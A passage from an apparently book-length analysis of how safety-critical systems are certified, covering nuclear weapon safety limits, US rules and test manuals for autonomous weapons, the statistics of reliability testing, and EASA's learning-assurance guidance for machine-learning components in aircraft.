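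### Nuclear weapons and the limits on accidents

Nobody can show that nuclear weapons are safe by putting thousands of them through plane crashes. Since 1968, US designers have worked to limits known as the Walske criteria, after Carl Walske, the official who issued them. In normal conditions, the chance that a malfunction causes a nuclear detonation must be no more than one in a billion over the weapon's life. For each accident, such as a fire or a crash, the limit is one in a million.

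The first limit is much stricter than the similar-looking figure for airliners, which applies to each flight hour. A weapon that spends 30 years in the stockpile exists for about 263,000 hours, so its average limit is

$$\frac{10^{-9}}{263{,}000} \approx 4 \times 10^{-15} \text{ per hour}$$

In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of its arming steps as it fell. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a detonation.

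Modern designs surround the critical parts with barriers that keep out stray electricity. A "strong link" is a switch that stays open until it receives a particular pattern of 24 signals, which a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a part that the weapon needs to detonate, designed so that heat disables it before the strong link fails. A fire should therefore leave the weapon unable to detonate. Engineers can check the order of failure by heating the parts in a furnace.

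If each of two barriers fails in one accident in a thousand, and no single cause defeats both, the chance that both fail in an accident is one in a million. It is feasible to test a barrier a few thousand times, but not to test the whole weapon a few million times. As with the two landing channels, this figure depends on the barriers being independent, which designers try to ensure by using a different physical principle for each.

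### Certifying without a full test

A nuclear weapon must not go off by accident, but it must also work on command. Until 1992, US designers could check that a weapon worked by exploding one underground. The last of 1,054 US explosive nuclear tests, code-named Divider, took place on 23 September that year. In October 2025, President Trump called for nuclear testing to resume on an equal basis with other countries. Within days, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

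The weapons laboratories have instead used computer models, which they check against records of past explosive tests and new experiments too small to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Each year the laboratory directors tell the government whether they see a technical need to resume explosive testing.

One of their main tools compares a margin, $M$, with an uncertainty, $U$. In a two-stage weapon, the first explosion has to release enough energy to set off the second. Suppose the models predict an energy of 10 units, and the second stage needs at least 7. (These figures are invented, because the real ones are secret.) The margin is 3. If the prediction could be off by 1.2 units and the threshold by 0.9, and the two errors are independent, then

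$$\frac{M}{U} = \frac{10 - 7}{\sqrt{1.2^2 + 0.9^2}} = \frac{3}{1.5} = 2$$

A ratio well above 1 means that the weapon should work even if the estimates are wrong by as much as scientists think plausible. If ageing lowers the predicted energy to 9, the ratio falls to 1.3, which still appears acceptable. But if both errors come from the same flaw in the model, it is safer to add them directly. $U$ is then 2.1 and the ratio drops to 0.95, so the margin no longer covers the uncertainty. The result therefore depends at least as much on a realistic estimate of $U$ as on the margin. The ratio also doesn't give a probability of failure unless scientists know how likely errors of each size are.

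Scientists can use physics to make the estimate. Many weapons boost the first explosion with tritium gas, which has a half-life of about 12.3 years. Scientists can calculate how the margin will shrink as the gas decays, so technicians can replace it in time. The threshold also comes from physics, through equations that scientists once checked against explosive tests.

The missile's network has no such equations behind it. Engineers could define a margin. If the network attacks when its score for "tank" exceeds 0.5, and a tractor scores 0.1, the margin against attacking the tractor is 0.4. But they have no theory to predict whether mud, snow or an unfamiliar trailer would move that score by 0.01 or by 0.8. They can measure the spread on sample images to get a $U$ for similar scenes, but they have little basis for applying it to others. The nuclear laboratories can do without full tests because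 they have a physical theory and a thousand earlier explosions to check it against, so their experience is a poor precedent for approving a network on simulation alone.

### How Directive 3000.09 reaches learned components

Officials designed most of these reviews for conventional weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, adds rules for weapons that select targets or guide themselves to them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected.

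The same network can therefore fall under different rules. A missile is semi-autonomous if a soldier marks one tank and the missile merely follows it, but autonomous if the soldier sends it to search a valley and attack any tank it finds. The directive doesn't cover unarmed aircraft, so it doesn't apply to a runway network on a transport plane.

Both kinds of armed system need rigorous verification and validation, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. The weapon has to work against an enemy who adapts and uses feasible countermeasures. It must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. In effect, these limits give the weapon an operational domain with an enforced boundary, which the runway detector in LARD 2.0 did not have.

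The directive also requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but it sets no numerical limit like those for airliners or nuclear weapons. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Without a threshold, a test team can report how often the missile attacked the wrong vehicle, but somebody else has to decide whether that is too often.

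The Congressional Research Service notes that testers have to evaluate a system again if machine learning changes how it operates. As in civil aviation, this favours a frozen network.

Autonomous weapons also normally need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. A previously approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Somebody has to judge whether retraining a network changes the weapon that much, because the number of changed weights isn't enough to decide it.

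Several uses are exempt from the review, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships by shooting down incoming missiles, as long as they target only equipment. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon statement from March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. So for at least the policy's first six years, outsiders had no record from which to judge how strict the review was.

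The directive also does not require a person to approve each attack. It asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean a commander's decision about where and when to launch, and it sets out an approval route for weapons that attack without further human intervention. A defence official nevertheless told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop.

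### The revision ordered for September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), also requires a yearly review so that the policy keeps up with AI. It calls for rigorous testing as well as faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers.

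Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week later, asking how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who led work on the 2023 version, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, though he also favoured a law to keep people central to decisions about force. Troops have an obvious interest in weapons that work, but they received the P-8A before it did everything they needed.

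The government had not published a new version of the 2023 directive by late September, according to 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report that cites the *Washington Post*. 谭 also reports that US and Russian diplomats pressed that month for cuts to a United Nations text on autonomous weapons. The cuts included requirements that such weapons work predictably and reliably, and several passages in the directive resemble the deleted ones. The resemblance may indicate what officials want to change at home, but it doesn't establish what the revision contains.

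The Senate's draft defence bill would make some of the directive's testing provisions legally binding for fully autonomous weapons, NOTUS reported in June. The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Existing law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain its reasons.

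### Testing the model inside the weapon

*DoD Manual 5000.101*, which the Pentagon test office issued on 9 December 2024, gives more detailed instructions for operational and live-fire testing of systems that contain AI, whether or not those systems choose targets. Testers must evaluate the model as part of the complete system. They may also evaluate it by itself, and the manual suggests several ways to do so.

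For the missile, testers would have to examine how the network works with the camera, the steering and the soldier who launches it. They would also have to examine the effects of compressing or converting the network to fit different hardware. If the compressed version finds tanks just as accurately but takes an extra fifth of a second for each image, a missile flying at 200 metres per second travels another 40 metres before it can correct its course. The network would lose no accuracy in a test on stored images, but the delay could make the missile miss.

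Testers treat the soldier as part of the system. They measure how often the system does its assigned task, how often it does something unintended, how quickly it responds, and how much work it can handle. They must also run operational test cases, assess the consequences of errors, and look for emergent behaviour, which appears only when the parts interact or the system adapts. Some of the data must come from an independent test set that the developers never see.

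According to the manual, training is partly random. Two training runs on the same images can produce networks that behave differently, so a good test result for one doesn't necessarily hold for the other. Testing has to cover new versions of the model as they are produced and continue after the weapon enters service. This requirement is sensible but could be hard to meet, since a software team may retrain a network in days while an operational trial with troops can take months to arrange.

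As issued, the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, or to generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. The test office promised to update it when procedures for those methods mature. The exclusion doesn't ban such systems, and the general law on operational testing still applies to weapons that use them. But testers must work out their own ways to test a model that learned its tactics in simulation, or one that can answer the same question in many ways.

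That gap became more pressing in June 2026. The White House memorandum gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the most advanced AI models, most of which are generative. It set the same deadline for submitting standard test methods for review, so the schedule did not require the methods to be ready before the purchases began.

Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems, so a generative model that only recommends targets to a headquarters, where an officer approves them, might fall outside both the directive's senior review and the manual's test procedures. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

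## Evidence from sampling: how many test hours and test cases are enough

Testers can estimate how often a component fails by running it on a sample of cases and counting the failures. They don't need to understand a network's weights to do this, so sampling is the most obvious way to collect evidence about a learned component. But the sample has to grow as the permitted failure rate shrinks, and for the strictest targets it becomes too large to test.

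### Failure-free hours

Suppose a system has the same small chance $p$ of failing in every hour, whatever happened in the hours before. The chance that it runs for $t$ hours without a failure is then $e^{-pt}$. To have confidence $C$ that the true rate is no higher than $p$, testers run the system until a streak that long would have a probability of only $1-C$ for a system at the limit:

$$e^{-pt} = 1 - C \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{p}$$

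At 95 per cent confidence, the numerator is almost exactly 3. For the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, $t$ is therefore about 3 billion hours. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to accumulate that many hours.

The 95 per cent confidence level means that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. The probability that a system that passes is safe also depends on how likely it was to be safe beforehand. A system ten times safer than the limit still has about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3 billion hours, and after one failure the testers need about 4.7 billion hours in total to make the same claim.

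Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system fails at a limit of once in a billion ten-hour missions, testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see a single failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

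They found one exception, where a system receives an input only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. Testers can then cover the equivalent of all those missions in 16 days. This could suit an emergency shutdown device, but not flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. A runway network also processes inputs at a high rate. Testers could run stored images through many copies of it in parallel, but they would run short of images with known correct answers long before they ran short of computers.

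### Shortcuts that need even more testing

One possible shortcut is to run a program until it fails, fix the fault, repeat, and then extrapolate from a curve fitted to the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the target failure probability was about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. The fitted curve reached it after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

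Extrapolation is even less reliable for a neural network. Correcting one line of a program leaves the rest of the code unchanged, but retraining a network can change every weight and create errors on images the old version handled correctly.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the chance of a system failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 per cent.

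Independence is also very hard to test. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for a century and probably never see a joint failure. They might then assume independence and claim a joint failure rate of three in 10 billion per hour, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. Engineers have no better reason to assume that two runway networks trained on similar images fail independently.

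Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept reliability targets that they can measure or give up measuring reliability. Civil aviation took the second option for software and relied on development assurance instead. DO-178C offers no guidance on predicting reliability from figures such as the defect detection rate. Daniels and Tudor quote its explanation that available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

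Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by a different route. Imagine an assessor who starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally likely. After $t$ hours without failure, the assessor's probability that the system will survive another $s$ hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. An assessor needs a billion hours of failure-free operation to believe that the chance of failure in the next hour is one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether experience with similar products, good development practice or several diverse versions of the system could make up for having fewer hours, and judged that none of these could justify such a figure.

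### Miles for self-driving cars

The target for road vehicles is much easier to measure because cars crash far more often than airliners. In 2013, US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The figures below are for 95 per cent confidence.

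| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 per cent better than the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row comes from the failure-free formula. Measuring the death rate as accurately as the second row specifies would take about $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$ deaths during the test. The bottom row allows for a 20 per cent risk that the test fails to show that a safer car is safer. If the cars were only 5 per cent safer than human drivers, the required distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

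A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 275 million miles in 12.5 years and 11 billion miles in about 500 years. Commercial fleets, especially Waymo's, are now much larger, so they can reach 275 million miles in service. But the calculation was about testing cars before they carry passengers, and the size of these fleets doesn't make that distance attainable at that stage.

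Kalra and Paddock also noted that the human benchmark changes over time. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. Developers could measure crashes or injuries instead and infer the death rate, but they would have to assume that the proportion of crashes that are fatal is the same for self-driving cars as for human drivers. That assumption might fail if, for example, a car never hits parked vehicles but sometimes fails to recognise pedestrians at night.

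### Adding what assessors already know

These calculations use no evidence from before the test, although nobody puts a new vehicle on the road without some. Bayesian methods add that evidence through a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the assessors believed about the failure rate before the test. Assessors can rarely justify a complete distribution, but they can more plausibly defend a limited statement, such as 80 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand.

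*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) apply conservative Bayesian inference. This method starts from a limited statement of prior belief and, of all the prior distributions that fit it, uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

When the test has no failures, that worst case is easy to find. Let $b$ be the rate that the assessors have to demonstrate, and suppose they start with confidence $\theta$ that the true rate is no higher than a better value, $\varepsilon$. The most pessimistic prior puts all of $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and everything else just above $b$, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. After $t$ failure-free hours, their confidence that the system meets $b$ is at least

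$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon t}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon t} + (1-\theta)e^{-bt}}$$

The next table shows the testing needed to reach 95 per cent if $\varepsilon$ is ten times better than the requirement. The aircraft must have no more than one failure per billion hours, and the car must match the death rate of human drivers.

| Confidence before the test | Aircraft: failure-free hours | Car: failure-free miles |
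|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 3.3 billion | 300 million |
| 80 per cent | 1.7 billion | 160 million |
| 90 per cent | 830 million | 76 million |
| 94 per cent | 210 million | 20 million |
| 95 per cent | none | none |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the testing needed for cars to a feasible amount. The hundred-car fleet would cover 76 million miles in three and a half years. For aircraft, nearly all the final confidence would come from the prior. If assessors started at 90 per cent confidence, a year of perfect flying by a thousand aircraft would raise it to 90.02 per cent.

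The question is then where the prior came from. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions experience with earlier, similar systems as one source. That is reasonable for the tenth version of a flight computer from an established supplier, but harder to defend for a neural network, because two networks with the same design can behave differently if their training data differ. Assessors also have to avoid counting evidence twice, for instance by basing the prior on test drives and then including the same drives in $t$.

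Some assessors start instead from a probability that the software has no faults, as in Rushby's argument about perfect programs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accepts this approach for simple protection software but rules it out for self-driving cars, because nobody can expect their machine-learning software to be free of faults.

A more modest use of these methods is to control how quickly a fleet grows. The 2026 paper describes a staged approach in which a developer starts with a small deployment, conservatively estimates the probability of operating without failure over a limited period ahead, and expands as the record improves. This limits the harm from a bad system without requiring proof of a tiny failure rate in advance. It suits taxis better than airliners, because a single airliner failure can kill hundreds of people.

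### From hours to images

The failure-free formula also works for a data set, with images in place of hours. If a runway network makes no errors on a million independent images, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below

$$\frac{-\ln(0.05)}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 3 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per image}$$

At ten images a second, the network processes 600 in the last minute of a landing. Adding the error probabilities for each image gives a chance of at least one error of no more than $600 \times 3 \times 10^{-6}$, or 1.8 in a thousand landings. This limit holds even if errors within a landing are related, since related errors would be concentrated in fewer landings.

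To show an error rate of one per billion landings in the same way, testers would need 1.8 trillion images. A person who checked one label every second would need about 57,000 years to check them all.

A limit of 1.8 in a thousand can still be useful if the aircraft doesn't rely on the camera alone. A separate check that missed no more than about one bad position in two million would bring the combined figure down to one in a billion. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the camera and the check fail independently, which Butler and Finelli showed to be nearly impossible to establish by testing.

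The labels also have to be more accurate than the network. In MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning in aviation, researchers ran an error-finding program on MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits. The program flagged 120 probable labelling mistakes among 60,000 images, according to slides published by EASA (2024). That rate of two per thousand is more than 600 times the error rate that the million-image test is supposed to detect. Testers would have to investigate every disagreement between label and network by hand, and would still miss cases in which both were wrong in the same way.

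### Why neighbouring images count for less

A camera that takes ten pictures a second gets almost the same picture from one frame to the next, because the runway, the light, the weather and the dirt on the lens barely change. If the network reads one frame correctly, it will probably read the next one correctly too, so the second frame adds little evidence.

Suppose the million images came from 1,667 recorded landings of 600 frames each. In the worst case, the network gets each landing either entirely right or entirely wrong, so the testers effectively have only 1,667 observations. The limit per landing is then $3/1{,}667$, or 1.8 in a thousand, the same as before. But the limit per image rises from 3 in a million to 1.8 in a thousand, which is 600 times weaker. The errors would also be more dangerous, because software can discard one odd frame by comparing it with its neighbours but can't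 easily detect a mistake that persists for a minute.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians estimate the effective size of a clustered sample as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of images in each cluster and $\rho$ measures how strongly errors within a cluster go together, from 0 to 1. With 600 images per landing and $\rho = 0.1$, a million images are worth about 16,400, and the limit rises to roughly 1.8 in 10,000 per image.

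Landings at the same airport can be related as well. For example, a network might fail on every approach to one airport because a taxiway there looks like a runway. In that case, the sample size is the number of airports, not the number of landings. LARD 2.0 reserved about half of its 260 airports for testing. If a network made no errors at 130 randomly chosen airports, testers could be 95 per cent confident only that it would have trouble at fewer than 2.3 per cent of all airports, however many images they had collected at each.

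Adding airports would reduce that figure, but adding images of the same places wouldn't. Testers can therefore learn more by spreading a fixed budget over many runways, seasons and cameras than by recording longer videos. They also need to remove near duplicates. The same program identified about 4 per cent of the training images in MLEAP's photographs of aircraft dents as near duplicates.

The 2022 paper on correlated tests presents a model in which, surprisingly, a few failures can eventually let confidence in a reliability target grow close to certainty. This is probably because scattered failures indicate that the tests differ from one another, whereas an unbroken run of successes could also come from repeating nearly the same test.

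### Keeping the last data set from the developers

The Department of Defense sets out four kinds of data set in Manual 5000.101.

| Data set | Purpose | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers use it to set the weights | Developers |
| Validation | Developers use it to tune choices such as the size of the network | Developers |
| Test | Shows what the finished network can and can't do | Developers and testers |
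| Independent test | Shows how the network performs on new, realistic examples | Testers only |

The manual allows the ordinary test set to come from the same population as the training data. If every training image of a tank came from one desert range, the test images may have come from there too, and a good score would be weak evidence of performance on tanks in a forest. The independent set must share no examples with the other sets. It must include familiar and unfamiliar kinds of scenes and some faulty inputs, and it may contain synthetic images.

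Developers must not see it because the failure-free formula assumes that they had one attempt. A network exactly at the permitted error rate has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If developers try 20 such networks on the same images, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64 \text{ per cent}$$

This can happen without cheating, because developers normally keep the version with the best score. If they can also look at the test images, they may add similar ones to the training data, and the network will improve more on the test than in the field.

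Hiding the images only partly solves the problem, because developers learn something from each score. If a tester reports results for 20 successive versions, the developers have had 20 attempts at the test. The manual calls for the independent set to grow over time, which helps if testers judge each new version at least partly on new examples. It also calls for statistical significance, but its instructions on data sets don't specify how many examples are needed, so each test team has to do the arithmetic above for its own weapon.

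### Covering code, neurons and conditions

Failure counts depend on which examples are in the sample, so testers also want to know what they have missed. Code coverage doesn't help with a neural network, because a single image can execute all of the code even if the weights are badly chosen.

Researchers therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image. It avoids the worst defect of code coverage because different images activate different neurons. But individual neurons have no requirements attached to them, so a test that activates one shows that it can activate, but not whether it did so at the right time.

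Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated tests designed to increase neuron coverage (*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, 2020). The tests with higher coverage found fewer defects, and their images were less natural. A certifier who set a coverage target could therefore make the testing worse.

The MLEAP researchers used neuron activity for a narrower purpose, to check whether adding artificially altered photographs to a set of images of aircraft damage made a difference. The pattern of activity stayed the same, and they concluded that the network had learned nothing from the extra images. This seems a better use of the measure, although it requires access to the network's internals, which a supplier may refuse.

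Combinatorial testing covers conditions in the outside world instead. Suppose testers describe each landing approach by ten factors, such as time of day, cloud and runway surface, and each factor has four values. That gives $4^{10}$, or about a million, combinations. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values at least once, such as dusk with a wet runway. This can be very effective for hand-written software. In a 2004 study for the US standards agency NIST, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found that no failure they examined needed more than six factors to trigger it.

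A network has no comparable guarantee, because it responds to pixels and may depend on something nobody listed, such as the colour of the grass. One image for each pair also gives almost no information about how often the network fails in those conditions. Testers can use the method to find gaps in a data set, then fill them with enough images to measure an error rate.

The manual also mentions fuzz testing, in which a program feeds the system large numbers of random or malformed inputs, and differential testing, in which testers give two versions the same input and look for disagreements. Because differential testing needs no labels, it would be an easy way to check that a runway network still gives the same corners after engineers move it to the onboard computer.

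### Noise and hostile inputs

A network that reads an image correctly should also read a slightly worse version of it correctly. The MLEAP researchers call this stability and define it with two small numbers. If an altered image $x'$ differs from the original $x$ by less than $\delta$, the output should change by less than $\varepsilon$:

$$\|x' - x\| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x') - f(x)\| < \varepsilon$$

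The simplest test is to add increasing amounts of blur, noise or brightness change and record when accuracy falls. Researchers did this with a detector of dents and lightning damage on aircraft. Its accuracy fell sharply for one class of dents and less for another, a difference that an overall average could have hidden. They also changed the speed of recordings given to a program that transcribes air traffic control speech, but judged that test inadequate on its own because noise and accent also matter.

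Testing with random noise is a poor way to estimate what an attacker could do. Suppose a network scores an image by multiplying each of a million pixels by a weight of about the same size and adding the results. If random noise makes each pixel slightly brighter or darker, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about 1,000 times the effect of one pixel. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all push the score the same way. The score then moves by a million times the effect of one pixel, even though the image looks no more altered.

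Real networks are more complicated, but attackers can calculate the most damaging direction with the same mathematics developers use to train them. Testers run these attacks themselves and record how small a change is enough to cause an error. A successful attack reveals a weakness, but a failed one doesn't rule weaknesses out, because a better attack may still succeed.

Formal methods, which use mathematics to check every possible change within a limit, can give a stronger answer. The MLEAP researchers tried two on a small network for detecting craters in space images. When every pixel could vary by up to one unit of brightness, one method showed that the network's output was stable for 1,129 of 1,312 images, and the other showed this for 1,212. With two units, the numbers fell to 72 and 157. Because both methods overestimate the range of possible outputs, the researchers couldn't tell whether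 the network was that fragile or the methods were too cautious. Finding an attack that changed the output within two units would have shown that the network was fragile for that image.

None of the sample-size arithmetic applies to a deliberate attack, because the formula for $t$ assumes that failures occur at random with a fixed probability. An enemy who discovers that a certain paint pattern hides a tank from the missile's network will use it every time, so a failure that testers rated at one in a million could happen on every shot.

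### What MLEAP found about generalisation and data

Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis ran MLEAP from May 2022 to May 2024 with about €1.5 million of European Union funding. Besides the damage detector and the speech transcriber, they studied networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid a collision. EASA (2024) is using the results in its work on rules for AI.

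One of their aims was to find out whether theory could replace some of the testing. A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a network can perform on new examples than on the ones used to train it. A simple version assumes that training chooses one network from a fixed number of possibilities, $H$, using $n$ independent examples. With 95 per cent confidence, the error rate on new examples exceeds the rate in training by no more than

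$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln H + \ln 20}{2n}}$$

If a network has 10,000 weights of 8 bits each, $H$ is $2^{80{,}000}$. With 600 million examples, the limit is about 0.7 percentage points. For a network with a million weights and a million examples, the formula gives 167 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent.

The researchers tested more than a dozen bounds, most of them more refined than this one, and found the same pattern. According to the MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report*, the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. Some measures based on the size of the weights were misleading, because networks that scored better on them generalised worse. Most networks that read camera images are deep, so a certifier can't yet use these bounds in place of test images, and even the 0.7-point limit is thousands of times too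 weak for the runway network.

ACAS Xu was an unusually favourable case for testing because its designers had already listed the correct advice for about 600 million possible inputs in tables. The networks only had to reproduce those tables in less memory. Developers can check the networks against every entry, so they don't need to estimate the error rate on the tables from a sample. The networks performed well but fell short of the target, which was to match the tables completely.

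The other two cases were more typical. Airbus's speech transcriber did very well on recordings from a few French airports and poorly on recordings from elsewhere. The damage detector was supposed to reach 95 per cent accuracy but reached only about 62 per cent on dents and 41 per cent on lightning strikes. The developers had only 37 photographs of lightning damage and used three of them for testing. Even with a perfect score on three images, the error rate could be as high as 63 per cent.

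MLEAP also looked for ways to judge a data set before training a network on it. The researchers called a set complete if it covers the whole operational domain, and representative if its main characteristics are about as common in it as they will be in use. They reviewed more than 80 methods and sources and tried the most promising. The MLEAP Consortium reported that no single method was enough and that experts had to interpret all the results. According to one method, adding altered photographs had made the set of damage images more complete but less representative.

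The two aims conflict because dangerous conditions are often rare. If 1 per cent of landings take place in fog, a representative set of a million independent images contains only 10,000 with fog. If the component makes no errors on those 10,000 images, the upper limit on its error rate in fog is 3 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the limit for the whole set. The higher limit is the relevant one for an aircraft approved to land in fog. Testers can lower it by collecting extra images of fog, but they then have to weight the results by how common each condition is before they quote an overall error rate.

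## Evidence from the development process: the aviation rules for learned components

No practical set of test images can show that a runway network meets aviation's strictest targets, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also wants evidence of how its developers made it. Civil aviation already requires this kind of evidence for conventional software, but those rules depend on detailed requirements and readable code, so EASA needed a version for machine-learning components.

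The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines learning assurance as planned and systematic actions taken to gain adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle new inputs and tolerate disturbed ones. *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*, an *Aviation Week* article, traces the idea to a joint study by EASA and Daedalean.

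Errors in the learning process include mislabelled images and test runways accidentally included in the training set. A network will still misread some images after its developers have corrected all of these errors, and the phrase "a specified level of performance" allows for that. DO-178C has no such allowance, so a conventional program that breaks a requirement on one input has a bug.

### The W-shaped process

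Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to design, then up the right side through tests of larger and larger assemblies. EASA adds a second V for learning, which turns the drawing into a W. Developers train and check the network on ordinary computers, then put it on aircraft hardware, check it again and integrate it.

The "AI/ML constituent" goes through this process as a unit. It consists of the network and the conventional software that prepares the network's inputs and processes its outputs. In the runway system, it might contain the code that crops the camera image, the network that finds the runway corners, and a check that rejects impossible corner positions.

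The applicant first writes down who will use the system, what they want to do with it, and which tasks belong to the pilots. Engineers then divide the system into functions and set requirements for each part, such as a maximum corner error in daylight. The process also produces a safety assessment. A reviewer who compares it with the component requirements might notice, for example, that a three-pixel tolerance is too loose for the position accuracy the aircraft needs.

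The next step is to define the component's operational domain. EASA wants it to be more detailed than the system's, with each parameter traced to its system-level counterpart if it has one. If the system's domain includes "daylight", the component's might add the sun's height and the range of image brightness. The record is a table of the parameters, their ranges and their links to system-level parameters.

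Filling in that table is hard. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that experts can often state the range of each condition but can hardly ever specify in advance how the conditions depend on one another, especially when weather is involved. They build the domain from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition $x_i$ gets a score $\alpha_i(x)$, which is 1 at that condition and falls toward 0 with distance from it. The scores combine as

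$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

A new condition that scores 0.5 from each of two recorded conditions gets 0.75 overall, and it belongs to the domain if its overall score reaches a set threshold. Software could check this boundary in flight. But a domain built from the data will look well covered by that data even if the developers forgot to collect some relevant conditions, so somebody still has to compare the domain with the conditions pilots will meet.

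Developers then collect and label images, write quality requirements for them, and check the images against those requirements. Their records should show where each image came from, how it was labeled, which data set it belongs to, and what errors the checkers found. If the checkers find, for example, that labels for 12 airports mark the paved shoulder instead of the runway edge, a reviewer can tell from the records whether the developers corrected the test set as well as the training set.

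During training, developers record the network's architecture, the settings, the version of each tool, and every training run, so that anyone investigating an odd result later can trace which data and settings produced that version of the network. EASA asks applicants to identify the training environment, but they have to qualify it (show that it is trustworthy) only if they want to use it as evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the preferred approach is to rely on the environment as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen network.

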